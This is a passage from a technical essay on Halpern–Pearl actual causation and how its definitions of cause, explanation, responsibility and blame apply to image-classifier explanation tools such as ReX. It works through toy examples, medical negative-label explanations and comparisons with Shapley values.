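The exact wording of AC3 can also matter when variables have more than two values, as in an example Halpern takes from Livengood. Candidate P beats Q by 17 votes to 2, and a third candidate, R, gets none. Under Halpern's 2015 wording, Q's voters are not part of any cause of P's victory. At least eight of P's voters must change their votes to deny P the victory, and eight are enough without any change by Q's voters, because if those eight vote for Q, Q wins 10–9.

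In the 2024 and 2026 papers, AC3 is worded slightly differently and tests smaller sets only with the same new values. Suppose that eight of P's voters and one of Q's switch to R. The result is 9–1–9, a tie between P and R. If any of the nine doesn't switch, P still wins. Read literally, this wording makes Q's voter part of a cause of P's victory. The problem can't arise with binary masks, where each pixel has only one other value, but it could if pixels can take any colour.

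### Starting from the blank image

So far the actual image has been the one with its patches visible. ReX starts instead from u₀, the fully masked image. Chockler and colleagues define a single-context explanation as a set E of pixels such that:

- restoring E in u₀ gives O = 1, meaning that the classifier returns the original label
- no strict subset of E does the same

E is a sufficient explanation because it yields the original label when everything else is masked. On the toy classifier, the sufficient explanations are the sets already found, {C} and {A, B}.

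Lemma A.2 of the ReX paper applies when the fully masked image gets a different label from the original. In that case, a set E is a single-context explanation exactly when E = 0 (all its pixels are masked) is an actual cause of O = 0 in u₀ under the 2015 version.

The proof is the previous one with the roles of masked and visible reversed. In u₀ every pixel is masked and O = 0, so AC1 holds. If restoring E gives O = 1, then changing E removes the outcome O = 0, so AC2 holds with W empty. Conversely, if AC2 holds with some set W, then by independence we can drop W, so restoring E alone gives O = 1. The two minimality conditions are the same.

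The mathematics seems straightforward, but the lemma is about why the blank image didn't get the label "bird", while the user wants to know why the photograph did. In the toy photograph, C alone is a sufficient explanation, but under the 2015 version it is only part of a cause of the photograph's label. A user who reads that ReX gives "causal explanations" could easily miss this difference.

The two answers are closely related in the toy classifier, where revealing a patch never removes the label "bird". To remove the label, we must hide at least one patch from every sufficient explanation, because any explanation left fully visible would still produce it. The sufficient explanations are {C} and {A, B}, so we must hide C and either A or B. This gives {A, C} and {B, C}, the causes we already had.

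Real classifiers don't always behave this way. A larger set that contains a sufficient explanation is not always sufficient, as in Kelly and Chockler's "eft" example. When it isn't, masking pixels outside a sufficient explanation can remove the label, and you can't work out either list of sets from the other.

The lemma also covers only one masked background. Halpern and Pearl define an explanation relative to a set of contexts, an approach that Chockler and colleagues find unsuitable for ReX.

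### Disagreements about the definitions

Chockler and colleagues list seven other definitions of actual causation, published between 2001 and 2021, including one by Beckers in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021). Halpern thinks Christopher Hitchcock's 2001 definition is the closest to his own 2015 version. Hitchcock's definition follows one causal path at a time and holds everything off the path at its actual value.

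Halpern objects that this can miss even a but-for cause. Suppose A switches on both B and C, and either of them is enough to switch on D. D would be off without A, so A is a but-for cause of D. But if we test the path through B by holding C on, D stays on when we switch A off. The same happens when we test the path through C and hold B on. This would be a serious drawback in a neural network, where one input usually feeds many units.

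Richard Wright's NESS test, which comes from law, counts something as a cause if it is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome. In the toy image, A is a necessary element of {A, B}, so it passes when all the patches are visible. It fails when B is hidden, because {A, B} is then incomplete. The 2005 version gives the same answers. In 2008 Halpern gave a formal version of the test, in which causes are always single variables, and found conditions under which it agrees with the Halpern–Pearl definition. All of his and Pearl's examples satisfy those conditions.

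Some critics argue that equations alone can't settle what caused what. In one of Hitchcock's examples, an assassin decides at the last moment not to poison someone's coffee. A bodyguard puts an antidote in it anyway, and the victim survives. Either the absence of poison or the antidote would have been enough for survival, so the equations have the same structure as those for the forest fire, where lightning and a match are each enough. But most people would call the lightning a cause of the fire and wouldn't call the antidote a cause of the victim's survival.

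The antidote is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions, but under the 2015 version it is only part of a cause, together with the absence of poison. Halpern finds this fairly reasonable but accepts that intuitions differ. As a further remedy, he and Hitchcock rank possible situations by how normal they are and ignore any that are less normal than what happened, such as the one with poison and no antidote.

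It's hard to see how ranking situations by normality would carry over to masked images. A photograph with a grey rectangle over the bird's head is surely less normal than the original, so a strict ranking might rule out nearly every test.

Other disputes concern the choice of variables, and the 2015 version doesn't remove them. In an example of Hall's, an engineer flips a switch that sends a train down the right-hand track instead of the left. The tracks join up again further on, so the train arrives either way. Did flipping the switch cause the arrival? Halpern compares three models:

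- If one variable records which track the train takes, the flip is not a cause under any version.
- If two variables record whether each track is blocked, the flip is a cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions but not under the 2015 version.
- If two variables record whether the train went down each track, the flip is a cause under all three. The tester holds "went left" at 0 and undoes the flip, so the train is on neither track and never arrives.

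Halpern again appeals to normality, since a train that doesn't go left when the switch points left is abnormal. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (Halpern and Hitchcock, 2011) addresses the more general question of what makes a model appropriate.

The toy classifier can show the same effect, using a change that Halpern makes to the forest fire model. Add a variable N, which is 1 if the wing and foot are visible and the head is not:

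N = A and B and not C

O = C or N

The output is the same as before for all sixteen inputs. When all four patches are visible, N is 0. If we hold N at 0 and hide C, the output is "not bird", so C is now a cause by itself. A and B are no longer parts of a cause. This case has the same structure as the Suzy and Billy example, with the head in Suzy's role and the wing and foot in Billy's.

Halpern considers this kind of change desirable. He argues that if the modeller includes a variable for the mechanism, the mechanism presumably matters to them, and the answer should reflect that. This seems reasonable for a forest fire. But whether a classifier has anything corresponding to N is a factual question, and masking patches and reading labels can't answer it, because the two models give the same label every time.

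## From causes to explanations that hold across a set of images

If someone covers the bird's head, the toy classifier sees only the wing, the foot and the sky, and the wing becomes a but-for cause of "bird". But a person who hasn't seen the image can't work out the label if they're told only that the wing is visible. They also need to know that the foot is visible, because a wing without a foot isn't enough for that label.

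Halpern and Pearl therefore make explanation depend on what the person asking doesn't know. They represent this with K, the set of contexts that person considers possible. A cause concerns one context, whereas an explanation has to hold across all of K. For image classifiers, a context is an image, possibly masked, so K is a set of images.

### Halpern's conditions

The image papers use the definition from Halpern's 2016 book *Actual Causality*. As Chockler and Halpern give it, X = x is an explanation of φ relative to K if:

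- **EX1a (necessity):** in every context in K where X = x and φ both hold, at least one member of X = x is part of an actual cause of φ.
- **EX1b (sufficiency):** in every context in K, the intervention X ← x makes φ true.
- **EX2:** no smaller part of X = x satisfies both halves of EX1.
- **EX3:** K contains at least one context where X = x and φ both hold.

"Actual cause" here follows the 2015 definition. For images, EX1b requires that pasting the pixels in X onto each image in K gives the original label. Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition of explanation had no equivalent condition.

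If K contains all sixteen maskings of the toy image, the explanations of "bird" are {C} and {A, B}. The set {A, B} satisfies EX1b because revealing both patches gives "bird" whatever else is visible. It satisfies EX1a because, when A and B are both visible, A is a cause by itself if C is hidden and part of the cause {A, C} if C is visible. It satisfies EX2 because neither A nor B is enough when the other one and C are hidden. The set {A, C} is a cause of the full image's label but not an explanation, because C is enough without A.

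Now suppose the person already knows that the wing is visible. K shrinks to the eight contexts with A = 1, and B becomes an explanation by itself, since the foot is the only piece still missing. In the extreme case, the person knows the whole image, so K contains only one context, and its label is "bird". EX1b then holds for any set of patches, so only EX1a rules anything out. A, B and C are each an explanation on their own, but D is not.

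Contexts can also differ in how the world works. In an example from Chockler and Halpern, three arsonists threaten a dry forest:

- In u₁ one match is enough, and arsonists 1 and 2 drop matches.
- In u₂ one match is enough, and all three drop matches.
- In u₃ the fire needs two matches, and arsonists 1 and 3 drop them.

They claim that the matches of arsonists 1 and 2 are together a "sufficient cause" of the fire in u₁ and u₂. A sufficient cause in a context has to occur there, contain part of an actual cause there, guarantee the outcome in every context, and be minimal. This looks like a slip, because arsonist 1's match meets all these conditions alone. It guarantees a fire even in u₃, because arsonist 3 drops the second match there. The claim would hold if there were a fourth context in which the fire needs two matches and nobody drops any.

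### Explanations that hold most of the time

EX1 is very strict, since a single odd image in K can rule out an otherwise good explanation. Halpern therefore also defines partial explanations, which need a probability for each context. A partial explanation has goodness (α, β) if:

α ≤ Pr(some member of X = x is part of a cause of φ, given that X = x and φ hold)

β ≤ Pr([X ← x]φ)

So α measures necessity and β measures sufficiency. The minimality condition now requires that no smaller part of X = x reach the same α and β.

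Take A = 1 in the toy classifier, with all sixteen contexts equally likely. D makes no difference, so there are four cases to check once A is visible:

| B | C | Output | Is A part of a cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| visible | visible | bird | yes, of {A, C} |
| visible | hidden | bird | yes, by itself |
| hidden | visible | bird | no |
| hidden | hidden | not bird | – |

Three of the four cases give "bird", so β can be as high as 3/4. A is part of a cause in two of those three, so α can be as high as 2/3. The best values for both {C} and {A, B} are (1, 1).

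For D, the best values are α = 0 and β = 5/8. β is that high only because ten of the sixteen contexts get the label "bird" anyway. Mothilal and colleagues' sufficiency measure had the same problem with D, but here α is 0 because D is never part of a cause.

Chockler and Halpern construct a more extreme case, which they admit is somewhat contrived. In a version with eleven pixels, the classifier outputs 0 when an even number of the last ten pixels are off, except that when all ten are on, the first pixel must also be off. Suppose 90% of images have an even number of the last ten pixels off. Then "the first pixel is off" has a β of 0.9, although that pixel matters for only one pattern of the other ten. If the even patterns are equally likely, α is 1/512.

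### When sufficiency is enough

EX1a is harder to test than EX1b, because it involves finding causes in many contexts. Theorem 1 of Chockler and Halpern gives conditions under which a sufficient cause needs no separate test of this kind:

- The inputs are causally independent.
- Every combination of input values occurs in some context.
- The inputs include everything that the outcome directly depends on.
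- Some setting of the inputs removes the outcome.

Under these conditions, any set X = x that guarantees the outcome in all contexts contains part of an actual cause wherever X = x and the outcome hold. The proof is short:

1. Take an image with X = x and the label in question. Some change to its inputs would remove the label. Choose such a change that alters a minimal set of inputs, Y.
2. Suppose Y and X had no inputs in common. The changed image would still have X = x, so by sufficiency it would still have the label, which is a contradiction. So Y contains a member of X.
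3. Y is a minimal flipping set and the inputs are independent, so Y is an actual cause. The member of X in Y is therefore part of a cause. ∎

The variables' independence matters here. Chockler and Halpern give a model in which A copies B, and the outcome occurs if either is on. Switching A on guarantees the outcome, but when both are on, B alone is the cause, because switching B off also switches A off and prevents the outcome. If only A is switched off, B stays on and the outcome still occurs.

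The second step applies sufficiency to the *changed* image, so that image has to be among the contexts. Chockler and Halpern say that one can also drop EX1a from the definition of explanation when the theorem's assumptions hold. That works if K contains every context, but it can fail for a smaller K. Suppose K contains just two versions of the toy image:

- one shows the foot and the sky (B and D)
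- the other shows the wing, the head and the sky (A, C and D)

Making the wing visible gives "bird" in both, and the foot and sky alone don't, so A = 1 satisfies EX1b and is minimal. It also satisfies EX3 because of the second image. But in that image the foot is hidden and the "bird" label is due entirely to the head, so A is not part of any cause and EX1a fails.

### Which images belong in K?

Kelly and Chockler compare several choices for the set of images. The narrowest contains only the blank image and gives the single-context sufficient explanations of the last section. A wider set contains all partial maskings of the original image, so the label must stay the same when the explanation's pixels are visible, whichever other pixels are visible too. The widest set contains every possible input.

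For the toy classifier, the blank image and the set of all maskings give the same answer, because revealing a patch never removes "bird". To see a difference, we can make the classifier less reliable by adding two rules. It now returns "kite" if the sky is visible and the wing is hidden, and "airliner" if the sky patch contains an aeroplane.

| Images in K | Sufficient explanations of "bird" |
|---|---|
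| blank image only | {C} and {A, B} |
| all partial maskings | {A, C} and {A, B} |
| all possible inputs | {A, C, D} and {A, B, D} |

All three rows use the same network and photograph. The head is enough to keep the original label on a blank background, but not across all maskings, because some of them show the sky without the wing and the label becomes "kite". With all possible inputs, every explanation includes D, because keeping that patch of sky as it was in the photograph rules out an aeroplane there.

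Kelly and Chockler's "eft" example shows how the first two rows differ for a real classifier. The "ladybug" pixels were an explanation relative to the blank image, but not relative to all partial maskings.

Adding images to K can only make it harder for a set to be sufficient, so a set that is sufficient for the larger K always contains one that is sufficient for the smaller K. For example, {A, C} contains {C}. Kelly and Chockler print this lemma with the inclusion reversed, which can't be right, because {A, C} is not a subset of {C} or {A, B}.

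Under Halpern's definition, K can't consist of the blank image alone, because EX3 requires a context in which the explanation's pixels are visible, and none are visible in the blank image. The definition behind ReX keeps only sufficiency and minimality, so it doesn't have this requirement.

### Explanations from logic

The widest choice of K leads to a definition that researchers in logic reached separately. An *abductive explanation* of a decision, also called a prime-implicant explanation, is a minimal set of features such that every possible input with the same values for those features gets the same decision. In logic, a prime implicant is a minimal condition that forces a formula to be true. The prime implicants of the original toy rule, "C or (A and B)", are "C" and "A and B".

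Kelly and Chockler prove that abductive explanations are the same as sufficient explanations relative to K if:

- the causal model has one layer of inputs and one output
- the inputs are causally independent
- the classifier gives different labels to at least two inputs
- K contains every combination of feature values

The proof mostly compares the two definitions, which impose the same condition on the same inputs. Theorem 1 then supplies the necessity half of Halpern's definition. This step requires that the classifier isn't constant, because if it labeled every input "bird", no change could remove the label and nothing could be a cause.

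The last condition on the list is the hardest to meet in practice. Kelly and Chockler write that causal explanations "enjoy the same formal properties as logic-based ones" without placing restrictions on the model. This is true of the definitions, but nobody can run a network on every possible image. At each step, their algorithm tests only two images, one with the candidate pixels on a masked background and one with those pixels masked out of the photograph. A set of pixels that passes may still fail on another background, so it doesn't carry the guarantee of an abductive explanation.

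Logic-based tools can give that guarantee, but according to Kelly and Chockler, these tools are practical only for classifiers with a convenient structure, such as monotonic ones. Image classifiers are not monotonic, as the eft shows. The equivalence doesn't make the computation easier. Kelly and Chockler prove that checking a candidate explanation is still intractable, and this applies to abductive explanations too.

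It's also doubtful whether anyone would want abductive explanations of photographs. An explanation would probably have to cover most of the image to leave no room for someone to paint in an aeroplane.

### One vote or three?

Mothilal and colleagues had already applied Halpern's definition to classifiers, or meant to. Chockler and Halpern find three differences between the two definitions.

The most important difference is in EX1a, where Halpern requires the explanation to contain at least part of an actual cause, while Mothilal and colleagues require it to contain a whole one. Mothilal and colleagues also don't require the variables in W to keep their actual values when testing for a cause. Chockler and Halpern consider this an oversight, but a fairly harmless one because Mothilal and colleagues concentrate on but-for causes, for which W is empty. Mothilal and colleagues also always let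 K contain all possible inputs.

An election shows why the change to EX1a matters. Voters A, B and C can each vote for a candidate or abstain, and one vote is enough to win. A's vote guarantees victory in every context, so EX1b holds. The cause of the victory is always the set of everyone who voted, because the candidate would lose only if all of them abstained. When A votes, A belongs to that set, so "A voted" is an explanation under Halpern's definition.

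Mothilal and colleagues' version rejects it. If A and C both voted, the cause is {A, C}, which doesn't fit inside {A}. Only "A, B and C all voted" passes in every context where it is true. If the eight possible combinations of votes are equally likely, the highest possible α for each set is:

| Proposed explanation | α, Mothilal and colleagues | α, Halpern |
|---|---|---|
| A voted | 1/4 | 1 |
| A and B voted | 1/2 | 1 |
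| A, B and C voted | 1 | 1 |

β is 1 in every row. Under Halpern's definition the larger sets are not minimal, so only a single vote counts as an explanation. Each definition therefore accepts something that the other rejects. This is consistent with Theorem 2 of Chockler and Halpern, which says that Mothilal and colleagues' necessity requirement leads to Halpern's notion. The theorem also requires that no smaller set be equally sufficient, and the three votes together fail that test.

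The image version of this example is a photograph of a cat in which several separate groups of pixels are each enough for the label "cat". Chockler and Halpern suggest the ears and nose, the tail and hind paws, or the front paws and fur. Each group is an explanation under Halpern's definition, but only all of them together count as one under Mothilal and colleagues' version. Most people would surely be satisfied with the ears and nose as an explanation.

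The 1/4 is still useful to someone deciding whether to vote, because it is how often A's vote alone decides the election, given that A voted. But it is a mistake to require that number to be 1 before calling the vote an explanation. The more evidence a photograph of a cat contains for its label, the less often any one piece is decisive, so an explanation that meets this requirement has to include more of the cat.

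### Explaining "no tumour"

The labels so far have described something in the image, but medical classifiers also output labels such as "no tumour", and a patient or doctor may well want to know why. Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition covers this case without change. For sufficiency, the classifier should output "no tumour" with high probability when the explanation's pixels are pasted onto other scans. For necessity, there should be a minimal set of pixels, including at least one from the explanation, that changes the output to "tumour" when altered.

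Because tumours are rare, almost anything looks sufficient for the label "no tumour". Chockler and Halpern show that a single healthy pixel can score well on both measures. Most scans containing that pixel get the label, because most scans do anyway, and changing the pixel together with suitable neighbours can typically produce a tumour.

A simplified scan makes the numbers clear. Divide it into 100 regions, and suppose that 1% of scans show a tumour, which occupies one region and is equally likely to be in any of them. The classifier always gets the label right. Now take "region 1 is healthy" as the explanation:

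- Whenever the label is "no tumour", putting a tumour in region 1 changes it. So α = 1.
- Making region 1 healthy gives "no tumour" unless there is a tumour somewhere else. So β = 1 − 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.9901.

These scores are excellent, but the explanation leaves out 99% of the brain. The probability of "no tumour" is already 0.99 without any explanation.

Chockler and Halpern fix this by changing the population and requiring α and β to be very close to 1. They take the probabilities from patients whom doctors already suspect of having a tumour. If half of these patients have one, β for region 1 falls to 1 − 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.505. For β to reach 0.99, the explanation has to include 98 of the 100 regions.

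That is nearly the whole scan, but real tumours are more likely in some places than others. If ten regions account for 90% of tumours, those regions together have a β of 1 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95, so someone willing to accept 0.95 gets a much shorter explanation. Chockler and Halpern compare this to a radiologist who points out the most suspicious areas and says why each is harmless. They suggest getting such an answer by either lowering β or restricting K to scans in which every unsuspicious region has a neutral colour.

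In the example, restricting K in this way raises β for the ten regions from 0.95 to 1 without adding any information about the patient. β rises only because K now excludes the 5% of suspected patients with a tumour elsewhere. This may be fine if the doctor has other reasons to rule out the other regions, but the explanation should come with a statement of what K contains.

Chockler and Halpern also propose covering the scan with a "net" of pixels that can't be part of a tumour, spaced more closely than the smallest tumour the model recognises. If the smallest tumour were a 16 × 16 block, a net of pixels 16 apart in each direction would overlap every tumour the model recognises, and a 224 × 224 scan would need only 196 of them. Tumours look light on MRI scans, so the net could consist of small dark grey patches. A net like this wouldn't explain why an image contains no cat, since cats come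 in many colours. The proposal also assumes that the network won't report a tumour with a dark spot in it, which someone would have to test.

### From the definition to working tools

Chockler and Halpern left the algorithm for later work. Existing tools start from a ranking of pixels, but a brain tumour can appear anywhere, so there is no obvious ranking for "no tumour".

The binary masks of Chockler, Kelly and colleagues create another difficulty. A completely masked scan would presumably also get the label "no tumour", so the smallest sufficient set would be empty. And if no masking of a healthy scan produces "tumour", nothing in the model counts as a cause of "no tumour". To represent a tumour that isn't there, the model has to let pixels take values from outside the scan.

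Some earlier work had addressed explanations of absence, although Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that nobody had. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) introduced "pertinent negatives", factors whose absence is necessary for a classification. In its medical example, cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, and the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. *Towards Trust of Explainable AI in Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2023) applied two methods to scans in which a model had found no nodule. Both highlighted the corners or borders of the image, whether the model was right or had missed a nodule. This suggests that the model found nothing of interest inside the scan, but it doesn't help a doctor tell a healthy patient from a missed diagnosis.

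Kelly, Chockler and Blake (2025) presented the promised algorithm a year later in *Explaining Negative Classifications of AI Models in Tumor Diagnosis*. Their tool, nito, treats the classifier as a black box. It does the heavy computation in advance, using the model and a dataset to build an explanation template, and then only projects the template onto each new scan. The ReX developers say that the algorithm uses their tool's explanations. Kelly, Chockler and Blake tested nito on several medical datasets to show that it is useful for solid tumours, and they discuss how the implementation differs from the theory.

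Precomputing the template makes sense because where tumours tend to occur and which ones the model recognises are facts about the data and the model. However, the explanation seems to take its locations from the template and only its pixel values from the new scan. A fixed template would therefore have trouble identifying the most suspicious regions in one patient's scan, which are what Chockler and Halpern's radiologist looks for.

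In September 2026 the group tried another approach. Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, say that explanations based on masking are less informative for negative scans, and produce altered images instead. Their method works as follows:

1. Find the most similar scan that the classifier labels positive, and look up its ReX explanation.
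2. Choose a small rectangle in the negative scan, by default at the location of the explanation in the positive one.
3. Move the pixel values in the rectangle step by step towards values from that explanation, until the label changes.
4. If the label doesn't change, try a larger rectangle.

Kelly and colleagues tested this on 560 brain images and 277 skin images that the classifiers had labelled negative, rightly or wrongly. The better version changed the label for 85% of the brain images while staying within a distance of 0.25 on LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. It changed the label for 67% of the skin images, with a looser limit of 0.48. With a still looser limit for the skin images, methods based on generative models succeeded more often, but they altered much more of the picture.

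An altered scan of this kind helps establish the necessity half of the definition, because it shows a set of pixels whose alteration changes the label to "tumour". It doesn't establish sufficiency, because a doctor can't learn from it which pixels rule out a tumour elsewhere. Kelly and colleagues don't require the altered region to look like a real tumour, because they aim to audit the classifier. If a change that looks nothing like disease produces a positive label, the auditor has found a weakness in the model.

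## Computing the degree of responsibility

Under the 2005 version of the definition, every vote for the winner is a cause of the victory, whether the result is 11–0 or 6–5. The definition doesn't rank causes, but most people would probably say that a vote matters more when the result is close. A heat map of an image also needs a ranking, because it has to show some pixels as hotter than others, and the definition only divides pixels into causes and non-causes.

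### Votes and margins

In their 2004 paper, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of responsibility of X = x for an outcome as 0 if X = x is not a cause of it, and otherwise as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables whose values have to change before the outcome depends on X.

In the 11–0 election, a vote becomes decisive only after five other voters switch sides and make the result 6–5, so k = 5 and each voter has responsibility 1/6. In the 6–5 election, each winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and each winning voter has responsibility 1. The five people who voted for the loser have responsibility 0 because they didn't cause the victory. If the winner gets all of 1,001 votes, 500 other voters have to switch first, so each voter has responsibility 1/501.

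More generally, suppose the winner gets a votes, the loser gets b, and the total is odd. It takes (a − b − 1)/2 switches to bring the lead down to a single vote, so each winning voter has responsibility

2/(a − b + 1)

A winning voter's degree of responsibility depends only on the margin of victory. A winning voter in a 1,001–990 election has a degree of 1/6, the same as a voter in the 11–0 election, even though there are 91 times as many winning voters. This makes sense if the degree measures how close a vote came to being decisive. The degrees aren't shares of the credit, for which this result would make less sense, since the six winning voters in the 6–5 election each have a degree of 1, for a total of 6.

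Engineers can read the score as a measure of fault tolerance. In Chockler's hardware example, where three grants follow one request, each grant has responsibility 1/3, and the system would still meet its specification if any two failed. Similarly, if each patch of an image is either visible or hidden and the highest score of any patch is 1/m, hiding any m − 1 patches leaves the label unchanged.

### Does holding a variable count?

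In the formula above, k counts only the variables that the tester changes, which matters for Suzy and Billy. If the tester holds BH (whether Billy's rock hits) at its actual value of 0, only Suzy's throw has to change, so k = 0 and her responsibility is 1. Chockler and Halpern add that a modeller might rule out this contingency, because it involves Billy missing although he never misses. The tester then has to stop Billy from throwing, so k = 1 and Suzy's responsibility is 1/2. (The introduction to their paper gives 1/2 without this condition.)

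Under the 2015 version of the definition the tester never changes the variables in W, so k would always be 0. Chockler and colleagues give Halpern's later formula, which is

1/(|X| + |W|)

Here |X| is the number of variables in the cause, |W| is the number of variables held at their actual values, and the tester minimizes |X| + |W|. A single variable's score is the highest score of any cause that contains it. In the 11–0 election, a cause consists of six votes and W is empty, so each voter again gets 1/6. Suzy now gets 1/2, because her throw is the only variable in the cause and the tester has to hold one other variable, BH, at its actual value.

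Chockler's 2016 survey also gives Suzy 1/2. It keeps the 2005 version of the definition but takes k to be the size of W, which includes variables that the tester only holds fixed. Suzy's degree of responsibility can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same events, depending on how k is defined.

For independent on/off inputs, such as masked patches, the 1/(k + 1) score under the 2005 version always equals the 2015 score. To see why, suppose k is the smallest number of other patches the tester must change before the label depends on patch P.

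1. Changing P and the k other patches together removes the label, so these k + 1 patches contain a minimal flipping set.
2. Part (b) of the 2005 version says that changing any of the k others without P leaves the label in place. So the minimal flipping set contains P.
3. A minimal flipping set containing P can't have fewer than k + 1 members. If it did, its other members would be a contingency with fewer than k changes.
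4. So the smallest 2015 cause containing P has k + 1 members. W is empty, and the score is 1/(k + 1). ∎

The 2004 paper used the 2001 version of the definition, whose weaker part (b) can lead to a different degree of responsibility. If someone covers the bird's foot beforehand, the 2001 version still counts the wing as a cause, through a contingency with two changes. The wing's degree of responsibility is therefore 1/3 under the 2001 version and 0 under the later versions.

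### Scores for the four patches

Now take the toy image with all four patches visible. Hiding one patch at a time never changes the label, so on that test every patch scores 0. Responsibility by the 2004 formula comes out as follows:

- **A:** hide C, and the label depends on A. One change, so 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2.
- **B:** hide C, and the label depends on B. Again 1/2.
- **C:** hide A, and the label depends on C. Again 1/2.
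- **D:** no contingency makes the label depend on D, so 0.

The 2015 formula gives the same scores. The causes are {A, C} and {B, C}, and neither requires holding other variables fixed, so A, B and C each get 1/(2 + 0) = 1/2. D gets 0 because it is in neither cause.

Chockler and colleagues use a different score for ReX. The sufficient responsibility of a pixel is one divided by the size of the smallest sufficient explanation that contains it, or 0 if no explanation contains it. The sufficient explanations here are {C} and {A, B}, so C gets 1, A and B each get 1/2, and D gets 0.

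The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its players. For the toy image, start with everything masked and reveal the patches one at a time. In each order, the patch that turns the label into "bird" gets the credit. D never gets any, so the order of the other three patches is all that matters:

| Order | Patch that gets the credit |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | B |
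| A, C, B | C |
| B, A, C | A |
| B, C, A | C |
| C, A, B | C |
| C, B, A | C |

A and B each get the credit in one order out of six, and C gets it in the other four. This gives Shapley values of 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6 = 2/3. All the scores together are:

| Score | A (wing) | B (foot) | C (head) | D (sky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Responsibility, 1/(k + 1) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
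| Responsibility, 1/(\|X\| + \|W\|) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 0 |

### Why the scores disagree

Two simpler classifiers make the differences easier to see. One returns its label if any of n patches is visible, and the other only if all n are. With every patch visible and n at least 2, each patch scores:

| Score | Any patch is enough | All patches are needed |
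|---|---|---|
| Hiding one patch at a time | 0 | 1 |
| Responsibility | 1/n | 1 |
| Sufficient responsibility | 1 | 1/n |
| Shapley value | 1/n | 1/n |

Responsibility depends on how many other patches must be masked before masking this one changes the label, so a patch with many substitutes scores low. Sufficient responsibility depends on how few patches, including this one, can produce the label when the rest are masked, so a patch that works only in combination with many others scores low. The Shapley value divides a total of 1 among the patches, and each patch gets the same share in both classifiers because the patches are interchangeable within each.

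This explains why the bird's head and wing have the same responsibility even though only the head is enough by itself. Each becomes decisive once one other patch is hidden. Sufficient responsibility separates them, but it would be a poor guide to how easily the label could be lost, since the head scores 1 and hiding it alone doesn't change the label.

ReX's responsibility maps approximate *sufficient* responsibility, and a reader who knows the 2004 paper could easily misread them. Chockler and colleagues prove that their score equals Halpern's degree of responsibility in the fully masked image when that image gets a different label from the original. The head scores 1 in the masked image, but its responsibility for the photograph's own label is 1/2.

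The test that hides one patch at a time computes part of the Shapley value. Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020) prove this for tabular data in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*. When a feature comes last in the order, all the other features are already in place, so its contribution is the effect of changing it alone. The Shapley value also counts the orders in which the feature comes earlier, so C can get 2/3 even though hiding it has no effect.

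Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing patch. SHAP, a widely used tool based on them, averages the output over the possible values of the missing features instead of masking them. If each patch of the toy image is independently visible half the time, ten of the sixteen images get the label "bird", so the average output is 5/8 before any patch is known. The patch scores therefore sum to only 3/8, and they are 1/12, 1/12, 5/24 and 0. The head's score falls from four times the wing's to two and a half times.

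### Blame

Responsibility assumes that we know the facts and how the world works. Chockler and Halpern define a second number, the degree of blame, for an agent who doesn't. It is the responsibility that the agent should expect the action to have, averaged over the situations the agent considers possible before acting:

blame = sum over situations s of (responsibility of the action in s) × Pr(s)

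Their example, which they credit to the philosopher Timothy Williamson, is a firing squad of ten excellent marksmen. One of them has live bullets and the rest have blanks, but nobody knows who has which. They all shoot and the prisoner dies. The marksman with the live bullets has responsibility 1 for the death and the other nine have responsibility 0. But each of the ten thought there was a 1/10 chance that he had the live bullets, so each has blame 1/10.

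If the marksman with the live bullets was certain that he had blanks, his degree of responsibility is 1 and his degree of blame is 0. Blame therefore depends on whose beliefs are used to calculate it. A doctor who doesn't know about a drug's side effects may have no blame for a patient's death relative to his own beliefs. A lawyer would argue that the doctor should have known, and would use the beliefs of a competent doctor instead.

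Suzy's case shows the averaging with several values. Before throwing, she considers four situations equally likely:

- The bottle is already broken, so her responsibility would be 0.
- Her rock and Billy's will hit together, so it would be 1/2.
- Her rock will hit first, so it would be 1, by the count that ignores held variables.
- Billy won't throw, so it would be 1.

Her blame is (0 + 1/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 5/8.

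One can also average responsibility after the event, when more is known. In an example Chockler and Halpern take from Glenn Shafer, Joe sprays insecticide on his cornfield, which raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%. The neighbour catches one, which costs him $300. In their model, 20% of people would have caught the cold anyway and another 10% catch it only because of the spray. Given that the neighbour is ill, there is a 1/3 chance that he is in the 10%. Joe's expected responsibility is therefore 1/3, which suggests damages of $100.

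The average that defines blame can also be computed for image patches. Suppose someone is about to reveal one patch of the toy image without knowing which of the others are visible, and considers all eight possibilities equally likely. D never matters, which leaves four cases for each patch. Under the 2005 version, revealing the wing has responsibility 1/2 if the foot and head are both visible, 1 if only the foot is, and 0 otherwise, so the average is 3/8. The foot has the same average. The head has responsibility 1/2 if the wing and foot are both visible and 1 in the other three cases, so its average is 7/8. The head and wing have equal responsibility in the full photograph, but the head has a much higher average over all maskings.

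### Does anyone assign responsibility this way?

Chockler and Halpern's definitions leave out intentions and alternative actions, which matter for moral responsibility.

Degrees of responsibility only partly match how the law treats shared harm. Suppose Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit Ned's $100 bottle at the same moment and either would have broken it. Each has responsibility 1/2, so perhaps each should pay $50. But if it takes two rocks to break the bottle, each has responsibility 1, and it isn't clear that they should pay more. American injury law often doesn't divide responsibility in this way. One of its principles is that a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink because someone else also caused the injury, and if Billy has no money, Ned can recover the full $100 from Suzy.

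Chockler reports that the degree of responsibility captures the way people allocate responsibility "at a qualitative level". This supports the ordering, in which a voter has more responsibility in a close vote than in a landslide, but not particular numbers such as 1/6. The claim also concerns responsibility among people, not classifiers, so it can't show whether someone looking at a heat map would understand what a pixel's score of 1/2 means.

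### Only the smallest set counts

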